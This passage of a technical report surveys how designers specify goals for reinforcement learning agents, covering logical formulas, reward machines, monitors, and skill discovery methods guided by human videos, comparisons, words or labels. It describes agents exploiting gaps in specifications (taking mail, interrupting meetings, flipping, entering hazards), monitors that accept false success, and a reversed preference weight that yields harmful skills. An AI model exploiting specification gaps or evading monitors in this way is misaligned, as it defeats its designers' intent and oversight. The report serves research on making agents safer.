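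T ≤ 2n log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minⁿ)

For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 600 billion steps. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but the guarantee must hold in the worst case.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do without this information by guessing it. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, and sets the tolerance and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ as well. Eventually the guess falls below the true value and the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

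This is stronger than ordinary convergence, and optimal policies appeared quickly in tests on standard benchmarks. But the stage at which they appear depends on facts about the environment that the designer doesn't know, so the designer can't use the theorem to decide when to stop training.

### What the formula leaves out

Even an agent that learns to satisfy the correct coffee formula may take mail meant for someone else. The reward machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote for this task depends only on coffee, the office and decorations, but in their grid the agent also picks up mail whenever it steps on the mail cell. If the shortest route crosses that cell, the agent takes the mail too.

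Discounting makes omissions from a specification more harmful, because an agent trained with discounted reward will give up any amount of something the designer didn't mention for a small gain in something the designer did mention. For example, if the shortest route goes through a meeting, the agent will interrupt the meeting to save a single step.

An LTL formula does not constrain anything it does not mention. A designer who wants the agent to leave the mail alone has to write □¬mail, and has to do the same for everything else the agent might disturb. Each of these things also needs a proposition and a detector. When Greenman and colleagues asked participants to write formulas, some wrongly assumed that anything the formula did not mention would stay as it was.

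### Helpful steps written as requirements

A designer can also ask for too much. Suppose they know that the route from the coffee machine to the office goes through a certain doorway, and write

◇(coffee ∧ ◇(doorway ∧ ◇office)) ∧ □¬decoration

In the original building, every delivery passes through the doorway anyway, so this formula and the correct one produce the same behaviour, and the designer cannot distinguish them by testing there.

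If someone then removes the wall, the office might be 4 steps from the coffee machine directly and 12 steps through the old doorway. The agent still has to take the longer route, because a direct delivery earns nothing. If someone instead bricks up the doorway and opens another, the agent can't satisfy the formula at all. Every policy earns 0, even one that delivers the coffee. An agent that reuses old policies to satisfy new formulas, as in LTL-Transfer, would decline the task.

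The doorway was only a means to the goal, but the formula made passing through it part of the task. If the designer had supplied it as advice or as a shaping reward, the agent could have learned to ignore it once the wall was gone. The test from the start of this report, which changes the environment while keeping the task fixed, can expose this kind of mistake before training. It is less useful for omissions, because the designer has to think of the missing item before testing for it.

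### Monitors, examples and rankings

Designers can use the automaton that tracks progress during training to monitor the running agent and to stop it or alert a person when a decoration breaks. Alur and colleagues count such independent checking among the advantages of logical specifications over hand-coded rewards. A monitor can catch an agent that has failed to learn the task, but if it uses the same formula and detector as the training, it will also accept the undelivered coffee and the pyrite. A second detector that works differently would help with false labels. In finite time, a monitor can confirm that the agent has broken an "always" requirement or fulfilled an "eventually" one. No monitor can confirm in finite time that the agent will always keep the first or never fulfill the second.

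Translating a formula into plain language helps with some errors. Greenman and colleagues' participants made about half as many mistakes when explaining formulas as when writing them, so a second person who explains a formula aloud might well catch a missing "always". But English versions did not improve accuracy in Siu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the hard part was considering every possible plan, not reading the symbols.

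Siu and colleagues propose showing people example behaviours alongside the specification. For the faulty coffee formula, a program could report that "office, then coffee" counts as success, and that one example would show the designer the mistake. They also suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, since this removes the temptation to approve whatever they are shown. Their experiment did not test either idea.

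A third remedy is to rank requirements instead of joining them with "and". Alur and colleagues mention work on lexicographic objectives, in which the agent first does as well as possible on the most important requirement and uses the next one only to choose among policies that tie. If the designer ranks "use the doorway" below "deliver the coffee", the agent will still deliver when the doorway is gone. If "avoid the meeting" is also ranked below delivery, the agent will go around the meeting whenever this does not reduce its chance of delivering.

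However, a strict ranking can go badly wrong when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Suppose every route to the office carries at least a small risk of slipping onto a decoration. If "never break a decoration" comes first, the best policy is to stand still, because only that brings the risk to zero. If delivery comes first, the agent will accept any amount of breakage for a slightly better chance of delivering. For sensible behaviour, the designer must also specify how much risk to the decorations is acceptable for delivering a cup of coffee, which a ranking alone cannot express.

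## What discovered options reflect, and how human preferences are added

Many discovery methods receive no statement of the designer's goal, not even a faulty formula. How well a discovered option reflects what the designer wanted depends on the information available to the method.

### What each signal contains

Suppose two people own identical office buildings, and one wants a robot to deliver coffee while the other wants it to smash every decoration. A bottleneck method uses only the graph of which cells connect, so it finds the same doorways in both buildings. An observer who already knows the layout therefore learns nothing about the owner's goal from seeing which options the robot found. The doorway option also transfers well because it doesn't depend on the owner's goal and is useful for almost any goal.

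Influence is just as uninformative about the goal, and rewarding it can push the agent toward behaviour the designer dislikes. Suppose the state records whether each of three decorations is intact. By choosing which ones to break, the agent can produce up to 2³ = 8 times as many distinguishable outcomes, or 3 more bits. A method that rewards distinguishable outcomes therefore gives the agent a reason to break decorations. The designer could leave the decorations out of the state, but then the agent would have no reason to avoid breaking them.

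*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) points out that people have already arranged the places where they live and work to suit themselves, so these places contain some information about what they want. The paper infers preferences from the state in which people left the environment, and finds this especially useful for identifying side effects they care about. For example, an agent that finds unbroken decorations in a busy corridor could infer that people have been walking around them. A bottleneck score can't support this inference because it includes no model of how people act.

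Option-critic receives information about the designer's goal only through the reward. If the reward is 1 for any arrival at the office, the agent will learn options for getting there without coffee. Reusing options can also preserve a mistake after the designer has corrected the reward. Suppose the designer notices that the agent takes other people's mail, adds a penalty, and retrains only the high-level policy. If every option for crossing the mail room passes through the mail cell, the agent must either take the mail or stay out of the room.

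### Two arguments for neutral skills

If an agent learns skills without a goal, someone can choose the goal later and check that choice separately, and the same skills can serve many approved goals. But the high-level policy can choose only among skills the agent has learned. If a robot has learned to reach the office only by rolling, a reviewer can reject that plan but can't make the robot walk. A real robot may also damage itself while discovering skills, before there is any plan to review.

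An agent may also find a good method that the designer would have missed, such as the shorter route that opens when a wall comes down. This is a strong reason to leave instrumental steps to the agent, provided that someone can reject the bad methods it finds.

### Flipping, rolling and entering hazard zones

METRA rewards an agent for covering distance in the direction its code specifies, regardless of how it moves, so the agent can learn movements that could damage a real robot. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, a simulated two-legged cheetah trained with METRA from camera images flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Do's and Don'ts* that a four-legged robot trained with METRA mainly learned to roll.

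Agents also enter areas that people would want them to avoid. In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant in a space where only the north was safe. Only 20% of the grid cells that METRA's skills visited were in the safe area. In a different task, where the robot had to avoid holes, DIAYN's skills never led it into one, but only because it barely left the starting point.

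The hazard results show that the agent was indifferent to danger, not attracted to it. The researchers chose which regions to call hazardous, and METRA's reward did not depend on that choice, so an agent exploring in every direction was bound to enter those regions. The flipping is more worrying in practice because a designer could easily fail to anticipate it before training.

### Videos of good and bad behaviour

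Kim and colleagues' method, DoDont, lets a designer show the agent what to do and what to avoid:

1. Collect a few videos of desirable behaviour and a few of undesirable behaviour, usually four of each.
2. Label each pair of neighbouring frames 1 if it comes from a desirable video and 0 if it comes from an undesirable one.
3. Train a classifier p(s, s′) to predict the label, then stop changing it.
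4. Train the skills with METRA's reward multiplied by the classifier's output:

r = p(s, s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

A step that moves the agent 1 unit in the right direction on METRA's map earns 0.9 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1. Standing still earns nothing, even in a good posture, so the agent still has a reason to explore. Kim and colleagues also tried adding the classifier's output to METRA's reward, which would let an agent earn reward by standing still in a safe place, but none of these versions worked as well.

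The four-legged robot learned to run upright when it was given videos of running as good examples and random movement as bad ones. The videos showed running in only a few directions, but the robot learned to run in every direction. This supports the argument that agents can find useful behaviour nobody showed them.

A hand-written reward sometimes worked better than videos. When one side of the environment was hazardous, a score of 1 for the safe side and 0 for the other worked best. But when the researchers rewarded the cheetah for running and penalized flipping, its normal running sometimes triggered the penalty, and DoDont did better. The videos also required some reward design, because for the locomotion tasks the researchers filmed an expert agent they had trained on the true task reward.

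Multiplying the reward for an undesirable step by a small number reduces the reward but does not penalize the step. Suppose the code specifies "east", an episode lasts 10 steps, and a hazardous strip two cells wide lies in the way. If the weight is 0 in the strip and 1 elsewhere, walking straight through earns 8. A detour with four sideways steps earns 6, so the agent learns to cross the strip.

### Comparisons between behaviours

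Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, ask a person to compare behaviours instead. In their method, HaSD, the agent first practises skills without guidance so that the person has something to compare. The person then sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The method fits a reward model r̂ to these choices, using

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

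where R₁ and R₂ are the totals of r̂ over the two segments. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first segment with probability 0.73. The skills then learn from

r = α r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where α sets the weight of human preferences. As the skills change, the agent produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

The second term comes from LSD, which preceded METRA and measures straight-line distance between states. Hussonnois and colleagues compared HaSD with LSD, DIAYN and SMERL. SMERL first maximizes a reward and then learns varied ways to earn it. The agents learned skills in a round room with four hazardous areas. A high-level policy then used those skills to reach random goals, without any information about the hazards.

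| Skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL, learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's skills reached nearly as many goals as LSD's, with a 44% lower safety cost. Preferences learned during discovery can therefore still help when the later stage leaves them out. However, a high-level policy penalized for entering hazards might have used LSD's skills just as safely, so the experiment does not refute the case for neutral skills.

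A higher α made the skills safer, but they covered less of the room. The best balance is hard to know in advance, so Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a policy that takes α as an input, which lets the user choose α after training. The policy worked for new values of α within the range used in training, but not outside it. Preferences can also increase useful variety. In a room with a box, the simulated person preferred behaviour that moved the box far from its starting position. With every type of robot tested, HaSD's skills then pushed the box to more parts of the room than LSD's did.

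Hussonnois and colleagues found that a negative α can make the agent discover skills contrary to human values. The reward model has learned which behaviour people like least, so reversing the sign of α makes that behaviour the agent's goal. They recommend keeping α positive, but someone who wants harmful skills could ignore this advice, and a programming error could also reverse the sign. A more accurate model of human preferences would make a negative α more dangerous.

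The method also needs many comparisons. With only 40, its skills were about as poorly aligned as LSD's. Most experiments used a formula to simulate the person's choices. When the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves, which took an hour, the results were similar but noisier.

### Descriptions in words

*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* introduces FoG, which lets the designer describe good and bad behaviour in words. If the robot's joint angles are available, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short program to score each state. For the cheetah, the program checked whether the body had tilted by more than 90 degrees. If only camera images are available, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, compares each image with two descriptions, such as "flips over" and "stands normally".

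The score f(s′) is 1 if the new state is desirable and a smaller number c otherwise. As in DoDont, the score multiplies METRA's reward:

r = f(s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

In the camera-based cheetah task, DoDont flipped in over 35% of episodes. FoG flipped less often than both DoDont and METRA, and all three covered about the same amount of ground. The task was harder for DoDont than its original experiments, where the skills were learned from the robot's joint positions and the videos showed a plain floor. Here, all the inputs were images with a coloured floor, and DoDont's classifier learned to respond to the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture.

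Describing behaviour in words is most useful when the behaviour is hard to define in code. The researchers asked FoG for a "twisted" humanoid and showed ten people pairs of videos. The participants picked FoG's humanoid as the more twisted one 90% of the time.

The loss of diversity can be severe. When the researchers set the weight c to 0 and told a four-legged robot not to flip, it flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes but hardly left its starting point. With c at 0.1, it stopped flipping altogether and explored much further. Setting c to 0 probably left the robot with too little reward to learn from early in training. Combining requirements was also difficult. When the cheetah had to avoid both flipping and the right-hand side, it learned only not to flip.

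FoG scores one state at a time, so it cannot express a requirement such as "coffee before the office", which depends on what happened earlier. Hussonnois and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted L-shaped paths. Their agent and reward model could learn this preference only when each state included the last three positions. A reward machine solves the problem more generally.

### Spreading a few labels across the map

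COLLIE, Luan and colleagues' method, needs far fewer human judgements. A person labels short segments of behaviour as bad, neutral or good. Most of the experiments used 40 segments of 20 states each. The method then estimates the desirability of every other state from its position on METRA's map. If d₀, d₁ and d₂ are the distances from state s to the nearest bad, neutral and good states, the weight is

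w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

A state at distances of 0.5 from bad, 2 from neutral and 4 from good gets a weight of 0.23. Swapping the distances to bad and good raises the weight to 1.77. The agent's reward is again METRA's reward multiplied by this weight.

The map matters because states that look similar can differ greatly in desirability. An upright robot and a fallen one may be in the same place with similar joint angles, but getting from one state to the other can take many steps, and the map is designed to reflect that. When Luan and colleagues replaced this measure with ordinary distance between states, the safe coverage score in the task of staying north halved. To use the labels well, they ask the person about behaviour unlike anything labelled so far and introduce the weights gradually.

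Safe coverage is the number of safe grid cells visited minus the number of unsafe ones. The table gives averages over five runs. DoDont's classifier was trained on labels collected during learning instead of on expert videos.

| Task | METRA | DoDont | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 |
| Ant, stay within a range | −1,247 | −428 | 362 |
| Ant, avoid holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 |
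| Four-legged robot with camera, stay north | −201 | 115 | 128 |

COLLIE clearly beat DoDont only on the task of staying within a range. On the other tasks, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

METRA and COLLIE scored similarly for avoiding holes, but COLLIE's skills were less diverse. About 75% of the cells METRA visited were safe, compared with 91% for COLLIE. Together with the scores, these averages suggest that METRA visited roughly 1,780 safe cells and 600 unsafe ones, and COLLIE 1,280 and 130. COLLIE's agents therefore avoided most of the danger but also missed hundreds of safe cells. Many of these were probably behind the holes. Luan and colleagues found that the skills did not go there even with ideal, hand-designed weights. METRA rewards movement in one direction, so an agent gains little by going around a hole and returning to its original line.

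Most of these labels were also simulated. When real people supplied 40 labels per run for the task of staying within a range, the average score was 361, almost the same as with simulated labels. But they judged simple drawings of the robot's path against written instructions, and people may disagree more about what counts as a good way to move. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) addresses such disagreement by learning skills from many people's preferences and trying to preserve the criteria they share.

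### What a person can read from an option

Researchers hope that options will make agents easier to understand, but this was not their first purpose. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers originally developed hierarchical methods to improve performance and generalization, not to explain policies. How much an option explains depends on how people can identify it:

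| What a person sees | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Get coffee", from a reward machine | The event that should end the option | The route, and whether the detector is right |
| An option that ends at a doorway | Where the agent is going | Why it is going there |
| Code 17, or the direction (0.3, −0.8) | Nothing until someone watches the skill | What the skill does in situations nobody has watched |

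People can watch a learned skill and name it, but the name may fit only the situations they saw. A skill that looks like "walk to the door" might turn out to be "walk east" once someone moves the door.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, build names into the skills during training. A person labels segments with categories such as "running" or marks them as irrelevant, and a classifier learns to predict the labels. Part of each skill's code then specifies a category, and the agent receives an extra reward of

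log p(category | s, a)

for behaviour that the classifier assigns to that category. Someone who selects the code for "running" therefore knows roughly what to expect. This also avoids a weakness of pairwise comparisons, which are less informative when there are many kinds of behaviour to compare. But the names are only as reliable as the classifier and its labels. In a small test where the researchers did the labelling themselves, their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time.

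Few researchers check whether people understand an agent better. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticizes work on explainable agents for routinely leaving people out of its evaluations. Studies that do include people often ask how well they feel they understand the agent instead of testing what they can predict. Those self-reports can mislead because people can be confident but wrong, as they were when judging formal specifications.

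Gyevnar and Towers propose asking people to predict an agent's next subgoal. They note that researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal and no known objective way to identify an agent's true subgoal. Agents with explicit options partly avoid this difficulty, because the program records which option is running and where it ends. A researcher could stop a video just after an option begins, ask people where the option will end, and compare their answers with where it actually ends.

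Existing studies measure related abilities. *ReShap* (2026) asked people to work out an Atari agent's next action from a readable version of its policy. *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020) tested explanations of a robot's plan on 68 people. FoG's ten judges could recognize a twisted posture, but nobody asked them to predict the robot's next action. None of these studies tests whether people can predict what a discovered option will do, so the claim that such options make agents easier to understand is plausible but unproven.
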